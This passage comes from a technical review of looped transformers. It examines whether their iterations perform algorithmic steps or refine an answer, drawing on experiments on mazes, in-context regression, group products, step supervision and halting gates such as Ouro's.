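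Bansal and colleagues then altered the state of networks that had already solved a maze. When they erased the state after 50 iterations, the network solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network returned to the solution for its own input. The state also changed less and less as the iterations continued. They concluded that the networks converge to a fixed point, which would explain both the recovery and the absence of overthinking.

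### What later work changed

Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, found that this convergence was unreliable. In 30 networks trained to compute prefix sums, most layers in the shared block could enlarge their inputs, so the state could grow with every iteration and eventually overflow. They redesigned the block to be approximately a contraction, which made training more stable and let some networks use about a thousandth as many parameters.

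They kept K close to 1 because the networks need time to carry information across a large problem. After ten iterations, a difference between two states shrinks to about a thousandth of its size if K is 0.5, but about 90% of it can remain if K is 0.99. Fast convergence can therefore prevent a network from doing a long computation.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) varied the strength of input injection in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. Plain repetition did not converge with weak injection, while with strong injection it converged within a few iterations to a single fixed point that no longer solved the puzzle.

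A looped network can answer correctly without reaching a fixed point. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran Bansal and colleagues' maze network for more than 3,000 iterations. On some mazes that it solved, the state kept alternating between two points or two loops. The output head can map many states to the same answer, so the state can keep changing after the answer has settled. A network from Anil and colleagues did reach fixed points, but it became less accurate on mazes larger than 59 × 59. Bansal and colleagues' network solved every test maze up to 99 × 99.

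Knutson and colleagues' best candidate for the algorithm behind these results was dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks any open cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the correct path. On about 143,000 mazes, the network's output agreed with this algorithm 98.8% of the time. On mazes with loops, the network, like the algorithm, wrongly left the loops in its answer.

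However, the network did not match dead-end filling exactly. All the training mazes started from a dead end. When the researchers allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and more iterations did not help. Dead-end filling would still solve these mazes. The network had learned something that extended to much larger mazes but depended on the start being a dead end.

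### Regression, where a step is also a refinement

Linear regression shows that step-by-step computation and refinement can be the same thing. If the examples (x, y) in the prompt follow a rule y = w · x, gradient descent starts with a guess for w and repeatedly applies

new w = w − η × average of x(w · x − y)

where η is the learning rate. With a single example, x = 1 and y = 1, and a learning rate of 0.5, this becomes w → (w + 1)/2, the contraction from earlier. Starting from 0, the guesses are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Each is exactly what the algorithm prescribes, and each is also a better estimate than the last.

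Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, gave the proof mentioned earlier that training can favour this algorithm. They studied a single attention layer, without the usual softmax, applied L times. Its best possible weights perform L updates of gradient descent in which a matrix A replaces the learning rate. Each update multiplies the error in w by

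I − AΣ

where I is the identity matrix and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the examples in the prompt. If A were exactly the inverse of Σ, a single update would find the answer. But Σ varies from prompt to prompt, while A is fixed in the weights. Training therefore brings A close to the inverse of the average Σ, and the remaining iterations reduce the error that this leaves.

They also proved that training reaches weights close to these when the inputs have equal variance in every direction. The proofs restrict most of the weights to zero, so the model can implement few other algorithms. The proofs also require very long prompts. With two iterations and ten-dimensional inputs, the theorem about the best weights requires about 655 million examples. In experiments, training found nearly the predicted weights even when there were fewer examples than dimensions. Models trained with two or five iterations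 also kept improving when run for more iterations, as gradient descent would.

In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) object that the earlier error bound is no better than a single update can achieve. They prove a stronger result for looped models whose number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the dimension.

The number of iterations needed depends on the examples and the accuracy required. For a similar model, *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) gives an error bound that shrinks as exp(−T/2κ), where T is the number of iterations and the condition number κ measures how unevenly the examples cover different directions. Reducing the bound to 1% of its starting value takes about 46 iterations if κ is 5 and about 460 if it is 50. A graph walk, by contrast, has a definite number of hops, and stopping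 one hop early gives the wrong node.

The evidence is less exact for more ordinary transformers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained a one-layer block with standard attention on regression problems with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. It nearly matched a 12-layer untied transformer with 12 times as many parameters. During training, they ran the block for 20 iterations and scored its predictions after each of the last 15, which directly rewarded reaching a good answer early and keeping it. With input injection and enough loop iterations during training, the predictions stayed stable when the model ran for longer, but they soon diverged if input injection was removed.

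Probes recovered the best-fitting w more accurately after each iteration of the looped model. In the untied model, they were most accurate around the tenth layer and then got worse. This supports the refinement view, but it doesn't show that the looped model runs gradient descent, since other iterative methods also improve their estimates over time.

Yang and colleagues conclude that their model had not learned a general algorithm, partly because its error levelled off and partly because it did worse than the untied model when they made the inputs three times larger. The second failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because gradient descent with a fixed learning rate can fail in the same way. If x and y in the one-example problem both become 3, each update multiplies the error by −3.5 instead of 0.5, and the guesses diverge.

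### The fixed point of Bellman-Ford

Bellman-Ford also reaches a fixed point, after four rounds on the five-node graph. A looped transformer that performed one round per iteration would therefore converge, and measurements taken after convergence would reveal little about how it computed the answer.

The algorithm can even be path independent. If each round discards a node's old distance and recomputes it from the node's incoming edges, with S held at zero, the distances on this graph reach the same final values from any start. The usual version is not path independent, because it keeps the smaller of the old and new distances and so never corrects a distance that starts too low. If every distance starts at zero, for example, they all stay at zero.

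| After round | A, from ∞ | C, from ∞ | D, from ∞ | A, from 0 | C, from 0 | D, from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | ∞ | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

B is correct after the first round, A after the second, C after the third and D after the fourth, whichever starting values are used. A node's value can't be reliably correct until the node before it on the shortest path is correct. This version also recovers from damage. If someone changes C from 4 to 2 after the third round, D becomes 5 in the fourth round and returns to 7 in the fifth. The usual version would leave C at 2 and D at 5 permanently. Both versions work step by step, but only this one would pass Anil and colleagues' test or recover as Bansal and colleagues' networks did.

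The mathematical condition for convergence doesn't rule out serial work either. Suppose a model computes running totals by setting each total, at every iteration, to the previous position's total plus the number at its own position. The matrix of this linear rule only moves totals one place along, so all its eigenvalues are zero. Its spectral radius is therefore as small as possible, and the rule converges from any start. But the last of n totals may not be correct until iteration n. The spectral radius describes how errors shrink in the long run, and this computation finishes before then.

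### What would count as evidence for pure refinement

A model that only refined its answer could, for example, start every distance at zero and halve its error at each iteration. D's distance would then go from 0 to 3.5, 5.25 and 6.125, and A's from 0 to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. The distances would all improve together, and no node would have to wait for another. Apart from the starting zeros, none of these values is the length of a path in the graph. Finding them in a hidden state would be evidence for refinement over Bellman-Ford, provided that changing them also changed what the model computed next.

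Longer problems would further test this view. If the model only refined its answer, the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy would depend on the size of the initial error and how quickly it shrank, but not directly on the length of the path. A shortcut can also keep the number of iterations constant as paths get longer, so to support the refinement view, the errors would have to shrink gradually, at all positions, over several iterations.

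Recovery times can distinguish the two views even in a model that always returns to the right answer. A refining model should take longer to recover from a larger disturbance, while a serial model should take longer when more positions depend on the disturbed one. Bansal and colleagues' prefix-sum networks followed the serial pattern in the bit-flipping test described earlier, which suggests that they reached their apparent fixed point serially.

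The maze networks are harder to classify because Knutson and colleagues compared only their final answers, not their intermediate ones, with those of dead-end filling. If a network uses that algorithm, it should erase each dead-end corridor from the closed end inwards, and a corridor twice as long should take about twice as many iterations to disappear. If it refines its answer instead, all parts of the corridor should fade at the same time.

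## Which training choices produce step-by-step loops

Looped transformers that work step by step usually differ from those that don't in several ways, including the task, the loss and the training schedule. A few experiments change one of these and hold the rest fixed or nearly fixed.

### Weight tying

Sesodia and colleagues' cycle-walking models learned more reliably with tied weights, but untied models could also learn the task. Models can also be partly tied. Zhang and colleagues built transformers with an effective depth of 12 that rotate through between one and twelve sets of layer weights. With one set, the model applies the same layer twelve times. With three sets, layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 share weights, and with twelve the model is an ordinary untied transformer.

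More sets mean more parameters, so the researchers ran the comparison twice. In one version, all models had the same width (the number of entries in each position's vector), and the untied model had about ten times as many parameters as the tied one. In the other, they narrowed the models with more sets until the parameter counts matched. The table gives the fraction of positions each model got right on products of 64 moves, twice the training length, averaged over three seeds.

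| Sets of weights | 1 (tied) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 (untied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, same width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| S₄, same parameters | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A₅, same width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| A₅, same parameters | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At equal width, untying the weights seems to help slightly, since every other model did better than the fully tied one. At equal parameter count, the fully untied model did worst on S₄, and models with three or more sets of weights did not learn A₅. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reusing weights makes A₅, the harder group, learnable.

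The table does not quite support that. A narrower model has less room to store the group's multiplication table, and the same study found that width can decide whether a model learns to multiply two members of a large group, so the failures on A₅ could come from the narrow layers. Two sets of weights also did better than one in all four rows, which doesn't fit the idea that more sharing is always better. All the scores are low (0.21 is about 13 of 64 positions), and accuracy does not show which algorithm a model used.

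In another control, the researchers gave some tied models learned position embeddings, which an associative scan could use to look back by the right distance. The computation frontier still advanced at a constant speed, so a lack of position information is probably not what keeps these models from learning a scan.

An informal experiment with a smaller group also found that weight sharing favours serial work. Its models combined up to six symmetries of a triangle, for which the order matters. Transformers with shared weights usually learned to combine them one after another. Those without shared weights did so less reliably and compressed part of the work into their last three layers. However, the shared-weight models learned the serial method only when the training loss covered just the final answer, not when it covered every token.

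### Learning one multiplication first

To compute a long product, a model must learn both the group's multiplication table and a way to chain multiplications. The table has 576 entries for S₄, 3,600 for A₅ and 14,400 for S₅. Zhang and colleagues measured how long small models took to learn to multiply two elements of each group with 98% accuracy. The models needed about 500 training updates for S₄ and 4,000 for A₅, and had not learned S₅ after 40,000. A model twice as wide learned S₅ in 6,500 updates.

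No model learned long products in S₅ under the usual curriculum, which began with products of up to four moves. The researchers then trained on pairs alone for the first 20,000 updates before lengthening the inputs. All ten runs succeeded, and they got at least 92% of 64-move inputs completely right. Long products in A₅ and S₅ are in the same complexity class, yet some models had learned A₅ without this initial training on pairs. The size of the multiplication table therefore explains the earlier failures better than the difficulty of chaining does.

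The improvement may be due partly to longer training, not only to the order of the lessons. The new schedule lasted 62,000 updates, while the usual one had four stages of 6,000 to 12,000 each. Training for 62,000 updates without the stage on pairs would show how much the extra time contributed.

### Revealing one token per iteration

Zhang and colleagues also tried to force models to work serially by revealing tokens one at a time, as they had when calibrating convergence time. They gave each model two more iterations than there were tokens. This worked perfectly on parity, and the models generalized to four times the training length. It failed on A₅ and S₅, even when training also scored the answers for all the revealed tokens after every iteration.

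The failure on S₅ is hard to interpret because these models were not trained on pairs first, and ordinary training also fails without that stage. A₅ is more informative because ordinary training sometimes succeeds there. But it succeeded in only 8 of 22 runs, and at that rate four runs would all fail about 16% of the time, so a handful of failures would be weak evidence against the scheme.

If the scheme does make A₅ harder, one possible reason is that it leaves the model less time to prepare for late moves. A model that receives all the moves at the start can use many iterations to put a late move into a convenient form before the frontier reaches it. When the input arrives one token at a time, the model has only a few iterations to process the last token. Parity would be affected less because its multiplication table has only four entries.

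### Starting from a model that already works

The 14 models that failed on A₅ never got past the second position. The twelve models that Zhang and colleagues retrained with a new iteration budget, four on A₅ and eight on S₄, avoided this failure. All of them kept the algorithm while their speed changed. The four S₄ models that moved from the logarithmic schedule to one iteration per move also fully solved lengths that no model trained from scratch on either schedule had fully solved.

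These runs show that a model can keep an algorithm when its iteration budget changes. Because every run started from a model that had already learned the algorithm, they do not show whether warm starts make it easier to find. Similarly, in the triangle experiment, models that had learned the serial method from a loss on the final answer kept it when the loss switched to scoring every token. In both cases, finding the method was much harder than keeping it under new conditions.

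### Supervising every iteration

The most direct test of step supervision is in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. The researchers trained five pairs of looped transformers on eight-hop walks in ten-node graphs, with a two-layer block and eight iterations. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same examples in the same order. One learned only from its answer after the last iteration. The other had the loss

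ℓ₈ + (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ₇) / 7

where ℓ_t measures the error in predicting, after iteration t, the node t hops from the start. The extra terms also made the total loss larger, which the researchers did not correct for.

In a ninth iteration, the step-supervised model moved one node further in all five pairs, while the model trained on the final answer stayed where it was. Training had never included a ninth iteration, so the extra hop is some evidence that the step-supervised block performs the same operation at each iteration, though the test went only one iteration beyond training.

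Next they froze the blocks and trained linear maps, like those in their earlier experiments, to make each block stay at its node, move one hop or move two hops in the ninth iteration. The table shows how often this worked.

| Intended move | Trained on the final answer | Trained on every iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100% | 100% |
| One hop | 66.5% | 100% |
| Two hops | 50.5% | 13.2% |

The step-supervised models already moved one hop without the maps, so the 100% for one hop is weak evidence about what the maps do. For two hops, the models trained on the final answer did better in every pair, although their accuracy ranged from 28% to 67% across individual maps. Their training had allowed them to cover more than one node per iteration, and they kept some of that ability afterwards. This supports the earlier suggestion that the maps only trigger moves the block has learned, though the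 researchers tested one family of maps and another kind of intervention might do better.

### Targets from written reasoning

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, divided each chain of thought into rounds and trained iteration t to output round t. For 3 × 2 + 6 ÷ 3, the first iteration must produce 6 + 6 ÷ 3, the second 6 + 2 and the third 8. An extra output head predicts these rounds, and the loss adds this head's errors to the error in the final answer.

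A three-layer block was trained on three tasks together: arithmetic, edit distance (the cost of turning one string into another) and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. On problems longer than those in training, looped models did much better than a transformer that wrote out its reasoning. The looped model trained with a target for each round also did better than the one trained only on answers, so this step supervision did not harm length generalization here.

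For lists of 105 numbers, the intermediate rounds were also accurate, with most tokens in the eleven rounds correct almost every time. But each round covers ten numbers, so these lists need only one more iteration than the longest in training. Arithmetic is a better test of whether the model can keep repeating the operation, because the problems grew from 15 operators to 25 and each operator takes one iteration. The accurate rounds show that the intermediate results can be read, but not that the model uses them.

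The LOTUS method trains a looped transformer on the steps of a written solution without specifying which iteration should compute which step. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) placed 150 blank positions between a maths word problem and its answer. They divided the positions into six blocks, one for each step of the solution, and applied an entire language model to them for six iterations. Because each block has its own positions, training can supervise all six steps after the last iteration.

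A three-billion-parameter model reached 63.3% accuracy when training scored only the answer, 68.2% when training supervised the steps during the iterations, and 70.0% when it supervised them all at the end. With a separate decoder to read the steps, the order reversed, with 69.9% during the iterations and 68.4% at the end. Accuracy varied by about 0.9 points between seeds, so neither timing has a clear advantage, but both are clearly better than training without written steps.

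After the last iteration, the model's own output head predicted the correct token of the written solution 70.9% of the time. So training can make intermediate results readable without making each iteration perform one step. A model trained with five iterations scored 68.1%, which suggests that a solution with six written steps does not need six iterations.

Zhou and Lu suggest supervising only some of the intermediate states. In their construction, these would be the states that the model writes down as tokens. This might keep the model following the algorithm without fixing how many steps it performs in each iteration, but they have not tested it.

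### Hints in the CLRS benchmark

Step supervision has a longer history in research on graph neural networks. In the CLRS benchmark of Veličković and colleagues, the hints for insertion sort include the current order of the list and the positions the algorithm is working on. The standard network predicts these hints and feeds its predictions into its next update.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, compared networks trained with and without supervision on intermediate steps, called hints. On insertion sort, the network trained without hints settled almost all of its answer in the first few iterations. The network trained with hints changed its hint predictions in a more sequential order, but when they applied its final output head to the same intermediate states, the results did not match the hints well. They suggest that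 predicting hints may be a separate task for the network from producing the answer, as in the invented early-answer model, which keeps a log but doesn't use it to produce its answer.

The hint-free network also sorted about equally well, scoring between 89.7 and 91.1, whether its number of iterations came from insertion sort, bubble sort or a faster algorithm. One would expect this if the network finished early and did nothing in the remaining iterations.

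Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept the pathway that normally carries predicted hints back into the network, but did not supervise what passed through it. In their best-known result, this hint-free network was more accurate than the standard one with hints on 14 of 18 tasks. This count somewhat overstates the advantage, because one sorting network accounts for four of those tasks. Hint-ReLIC, a more elaborate use of hints, trains a network to ignore parts of the input that don't affect the current step. It beat the hint-free network on 14 of the 17 tasks with scores for both. The hint-free network's sorting score then rose to 98.7, above Hint-ReLIC's, with an additional loss that trained it to treat lists alike if their numbers were in the same relative order.

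Other comparisons are also mixed. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) found that hints mostly lowered accuracy on inputs unlike those in training. In *FloydNet* (2026), hints helped on six tasks and not on most others, but the networks with hints had 8 blocks while those without had 32 to 80. One of the six tasks was depth-first search, where standard hints also helped in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison (39.7 against 34.5). Both results fit the suspicion that this algorithm is hard to learn because so little of it can run in parallel.

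Hints can also fail because the network never really learns them. In the insertion-sort network that Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined, the hint error barely fell over 1,000 updates, while the answer error dropped quickly. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained for up to 10,000 updates, which may be why their network's hints looked more sequential.

The supervision may have to be very complete, since Mylonas and Spyropoulos's own network failed without direct training on when each insertion was finished. The position where the next insertion starts must wait for that moment, but information from neighbouring positions isn't enough to identify it. The network had a component that could gather the information from the whole list, but it did not learn to do so without a direct target.

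### Why imposed steps failed in one study and worked in others

Zhang and colleagues found that imposing a serial schedule failed on A₅ and S₅, even with supervision at every iteration. Step supervision succeeded in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* and in Yu and colleagues' work. The experiments imposed different things on different tasks, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

| Experiment | When the model sees the input | What the intermediate targets add | What one step requires |
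|---|---|---|---|
| Products in A₅ | One token per iteration | Deadlines for answers that training already scores | Recalling one of 3,600 products |
| Graph walks | All at the start | The nodes along the walk | Looking up an edge in the prompt |
| Arithmetic | All at the start | The partly evaluated expressions | A small calculation |

In the group task, a model must output the product at every position, so even ordinary training provides every intermediate result. Scoring those results after each iteration only adds a requirement about when the model must produce them. On graph walks and arithmetic, training on the final answer provides none of the intermediate results, so supervising them gives the model much more information about the algorithm. LOTUS is consistent with this explanation, because its written steps improved accuracy and their timing hardly mattered.

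The tasks also differ in how much a model must memorize to perform a single step. It can look up an edge the same way in every graph, but it has to memorize the products in a group, and deadlines don't help with this. The success of teaching pairs first suggests that memorization was a large part of the problem on S₅.

Zhang and colleagues did not test step supervision on its own, because the models that received it also received their input one token at a time. Two further experiments would help explain the original failures. One would supervise every iteration on A₅ with the whole input visible, and the other would teach the model to multiply pairs of S₅ elements before withholding any tokens. If both succeeded, the likely cause would be the combination of late input and an unlearned multiplication table.

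### The cost of a fixed pace

Step supervision makes it easier to predict what each iteration does, but it can hold a model to one rate of progress. The two-hop results on graph walks are the clearest evidence. A similar trade-off appeared when the same researchers fine-tuned the language model Ouro.

Targets taken from one algorithm can also penalize a better one. On the five-node graph used earlier, Bellman-Ford has not reached D after two rounds, so a model trained on its rows should output infinity for D after the second iteration. Path doubling has the correct distance of 7 by then, but training would count that as an error. Insertion-sort hints likewise steer a network away from comparing all the numbers at once.

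Another weakness of the step-supervised walkers was that they walked past their answer if they ran for too long. This is probably because every training question asked for eight hops and the run ended at the eighth, so the models never had to stay at a node. Mixing in shorter questions, with the answer as the target for all the remaining iterations, could teach them to stop while still moving one hop at a time.

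The pace may be easier to change than these results suggest. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their models with a new iteration budget, the models adjusted their pace to fit it. However, these models had first learned their pace without having to reach a particular step by each iteration. Nobody appears to have tried the same retraining on a model trained on every step.

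## Does the number of iterations track problem difficulty?

If every iteration performs one step of an algorithm, a question that takes more steps needs more iterations. The hop-by-hop model from the earlier example needs one iteration per hop. Anyone who knows how many steps the model performs per iteration can work out in advance how many iterations a question needs.

A model that only refines its answer can also take longer on harder inputs, so a link between iterations and difficulty doesn't show that the iterations are steps of an algorithm. Suppose each iteration halves the error in the scores for the possible answers, starting from an error of 8, and the model answers reliably once the error is smaller than the gap between the two best answers' scores. The model needs two iterations if the gap is 3, and five if it is 0.3. It takes longer in the second case only because the two best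 answers are closer together, not because the problem involves more steps.

A correlation between difficulty and iterations therefore fits both accounts. The meaning of "difficulty" in each experiment matters, since it can be the number of steps, the length of the input or just the model's uncertainty.

### Halting gates

Many looped transformers choose their own number of iterations with a halting gate. After iteration t, the gate reads the hidden state and outputs e(t), the probability of stopping there if the run has got that far. The probability that the run stops at exactly iteration t is

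q(t) = e(t) × (1 − e(1)) × (1 − e(2)) × … × (1 − e(t − 1))

and the last iteration takes whatever probability is left. For example, a model with three iterations might have e(1) = 0.2 and e(2) = 0.5.

| Iteration | Chance of getting this far | e(t) | q(t) | Running total of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | must stop | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The average of this distribution is 2.2 iterations. In practice, most models stop when the running total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this run stops after two iterations, but with 0.9 it uses all three.

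The idea goes back to adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced for recurrent networks in 2016. It stops a run when the accumulated stopping probability gets close to 1, and training penalizes extra iterations. PonderNet (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) introduced the distribution above. Its training penalty pulls q towards a fixed distribution that favours early stops.

PonderNet also uses q to weight the training loss. If the losses after the three iterations are 2, 1 and 0.8, the weighted loss is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.12. The gate therefore influences which iterations training pushes to produce good answers, as well as when the run stops. This makes the stopping point a poor independent measure of how many iterations a problem needs.

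### Ten operations in one or two iterations

To separate these two effects, *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) trained small models on expressions of up to ten operations in arithmetic modulo 23, where results wrap around (20 + 5 = 2). The models ran a four-layer block for up to six iterations. Some had a gate, while training for those without one scored the answer after every iteration, with a fixed weight for each iteration. One set of weights favoured early answers, falling from 0.30 for the first iteration to 0.07 for the fifth, with the remaining 0.17 on the sixth.

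The researchers then added simple stopping rules to the models without gates, such as stopping when the gap between the two highest answer scores passed a threshold. The table shows the average number of iterations needed to reach each level of accuracy, for models trained to favour early answers.

| Model and stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, same number for every expression | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
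| No gate, gap between the top two scores | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Simple linear gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Larger two-layer gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

Even without a gate, the models stayed uncertain for longer on expressions with more operations. The rank correlation between the number of operations and the model's uncertainty was 0.98, and it was 1.00 in models that weighted all iterations equally. Correlations this high probably come from group averages, so they are weak evidence about individual expressions. The distance the hidden state moved at each iteration tracked the number of operations less reliably, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.35.

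The number of iterations tracked difficulty in these models, but they didn't perform one operation per iteration, since about 1.5 iterations were enough on average. They may have done several operations in parallel. In (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), for example, both sums can be done at once, so the three operations take two rounds. An expression with ten operations can take four to ten rounds, depending on how they are nested. Popescu and colleagues grouped expressions by the number of operations, not by nesting, so their results don't show whether the number of iterations tracked the length of the longest chain of dependent operations.

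Popescu and colleagues found the same pattern on parity. With strings of up to 40 bits, models without gates reached about 99% accuracy in roughly 1.3 iterations, though they stayed uncertain for longer on longer strings. Processing one bit per iteration would have taken about 20 iterations on average. Fan and colleagues' parity models, by contrast, had as many iterations as bits. Popescu and colleagues gave every string the same six iterations and rewarded early answers, so the difference fits the view that training determines how much each iteration does.

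The gates did worse because of how joint training shaped the hidden states. Freezing a model trained without a gate and then fitting one produced a gate that worked well, but a new gate fitted to a model trained with one did no better than the original. The original gates did stop the model later on harder expressions, but one model trained with a gate scored only 76.1% even after all six iterations, compared with 100% for a model trained without one. A gate can therefore rank problems correctly by difficulty even when none of the model's iterations gives a good answer.

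### Ouro's exit gate

The language model Ouro has a gate that chooses which of four iterations to stop at. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary training would push such a gate towards always choosing the last one. Later iterations usually predict better, so the gate learns to choose them more often, which gives them more weight in the loss and improves them further. To prevent this, they rewarded the gate for spreading its probability across iterations. They then froze the language model and trained the gate alone to predict whether another iteration would noticeably improve the next-token prediction, rather than to predict the number of reasoning steps.

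On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, this second stage of training raised accuracy from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 iterations. Running all four iterations gave about 67%. Stopping when the hidden state changed little, without a gate, came within one or two percentage points of the trained gate's accuracy at moderate numbers of iterations.

Running Ouro for more than three iterations did not help it with hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger reasoning model scored 3% with one iteration, 52% with two, 70% with three, 65% with four and 39% with eight. If each iteration performed another useful step, the extra iterations should have raised the score. But this is weak evidence against step-by-step computation, because the model was never trained with more than four iterations and could also work through steps in its written reasoning.

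Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with simple stopping rules on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using both model sizes. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer iterations in seven, but did both in only three. Several differences were under one percentage point, so neither approach was clearly better.

The result of such a comparison can depend on how researchers choose the stopping thresholds. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, tested three methods on the smaller Ouro model:

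- Ouro's own gate.
- A trained probe that estimates whether the model's answer will change again.
- An untrained rule that stops when the probabilities of the answer options barely change between iterations.

Pagadala preregistered the main comparison and evaluated it once on a sealed set of 8,517 questions, with one stopping decision per question. The main results cover the three benchmarks in this set that also supplied questions for choosing thresholds.

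The loose criterion for choosing thresholds allowed an accuracy loss of up to one percentage point on the development questions. The strict criterion also required a statistical upper bound on the loss to stay within one point. With the loose criterion, the gate saved 35.9% of iterations on the test questions and the probe saved 33.7%, but five of the six settings lost more than one point of accuracy on those questions. With the strict criterion, the probe saved 23.9%, the gate 18.6%, and the untrained rule 23.8%, so the experiment showed no benefit from training a probe.

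The probe also failed on Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations that was not used in development. It stopped after the second iteration on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell from 43.3% to 40.1%. The signal is limited because an answer may stay the same either when a calculation has finished or when the model has settled on a guess that later iterations would sometimes correct.

### Saving compute and counting steps

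A gate can predict a low average number of iterations without saving much compute. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained language models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters with up to eight iterations per token. They distinguished the average number of iterations a gate predicts, the number run for each token before it stops, and the number the computer must run when it processes many sequences together.

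In one common design, training averages the hidden states from all iterations, weighted by q, and scores only the prediction from this mixture. Gates trained this way predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 iterations, but tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 iterations with a threshold of 90%. As in the three-iteration example, a modest probability on the last iteration was enough to keep a run going. Lowering the threshold made the model's predictions much worse, because training had never scored the state after any single iteration. Even after all eight iterations, reading only the final state instead of the mixture increased the prediction error by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, nearly as much as the 0.24 difference between the smallest and largest models.

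Wu and colleagues fixed this by scoring the prediction after every iteration and adding a strong penalty for late stops. With a threshold of 30%, a 370-million-parameter model then used an average of 2.8 iterations per token. But when it generated 32 sequences together, each pass had to continue until the slowest token stopped, which took 4.4 iterations on average. The model outperformed one without a gate by 0.022 bits per byte at 2.8 iterations, but by only 0.001 at 4.4.

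Ouro's larger model had the same problem. With a threshold that preserved its accuracy at predicting text, tokens ran an average of 3.55 of the four iterations, and a pass over 32 tokens ran an average of 3.96. Pagadala also points out that Ouro's released code always runs all four iterations and then selects which one's output to use, so its gate saves no compute. The savings in Pagadala's study are estimates for a program that would stop early.

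The amount of compute a gate saves doesn't show whether it follows the steps of an algorithm. If every question has eight hops, the hop-by-hop model needs eight iterations each time, so even a perfect gate saves no compute, although the iterations match the steps exactly. The early-answer model can stop after one iteration on every question, which saves a lot of compute, but its iteration count is unrelated to the number of hops.

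The choice of which tokens receive extra iterations is more informative. When Wu and colleagues kept the iteration counts their gate had assigned but shuffled them among the tokens, the prediction error rose by 0.008 bits per byte, about two-fifths of the model's advantage, so the gate responded to real differences between tokens. They then sorted tokens into five equal groups by how badly the model predicted them after eight iterations. The table shows results for the smallest model, with the improvement in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

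| Group of tokens | Easiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average iterations before stopping | 2.28 | 3.08 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 3.48 |
| Improvement from running eight iterations instead of one | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The hardest tokens received the most iterations, although tokens of medium difficulty gained almost three times as much from extra iterations. Some tokens, such as the name of a new character in a story, are hard to predict because no amount of calculation would determine them. Extra iterations on such tokens reflect uncertainty rather than a longer chain of reasoning.

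Ouro's gate matched iterations to improvement much better. With a very low threshold, the last iteration the gate ran improved the prediction by 1.1 to 1.7 nats in every group that went past the first iteration. Another iteration would have added less than 0.05 nats. These results don't necessarily show how many iterations each token needs, because Ouro's gate also weighted the loss during the first stage of training. Wu and colleagues found in their own models that such weighting mainly improves the iterations the gate already weights most heavily, so Ouro may have learned to produce each answer at the iteration its gate weighted most, even if the token needed fewer.

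### Stopping at length divided by speed

On prefix products, the right number of iterations follows from how the model works. As Zhang and colleagues found, the computation frontier moves through the input at a nearly constant speed of v positions per iteration. An input of length n should therefore need

T* = n / v, rounded up

iterations. The researchers measured v on inputs no longer than those in training, then used the formula to decide when to stop on longer ones.

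For example, a model that solves two positions per iteration should need 24 iterations for 48 moves. The logarithmic schedule used to train some of these models would give only about nine iterations, enough for the first 18 positions. On an S₄ model trained with this schedule, the formula gave nearly the same accuracy on 48 moves as the best iteration count found by trying many values. The schedule's count gave far lower accuracy, and running for much too long would have caused overthinking.

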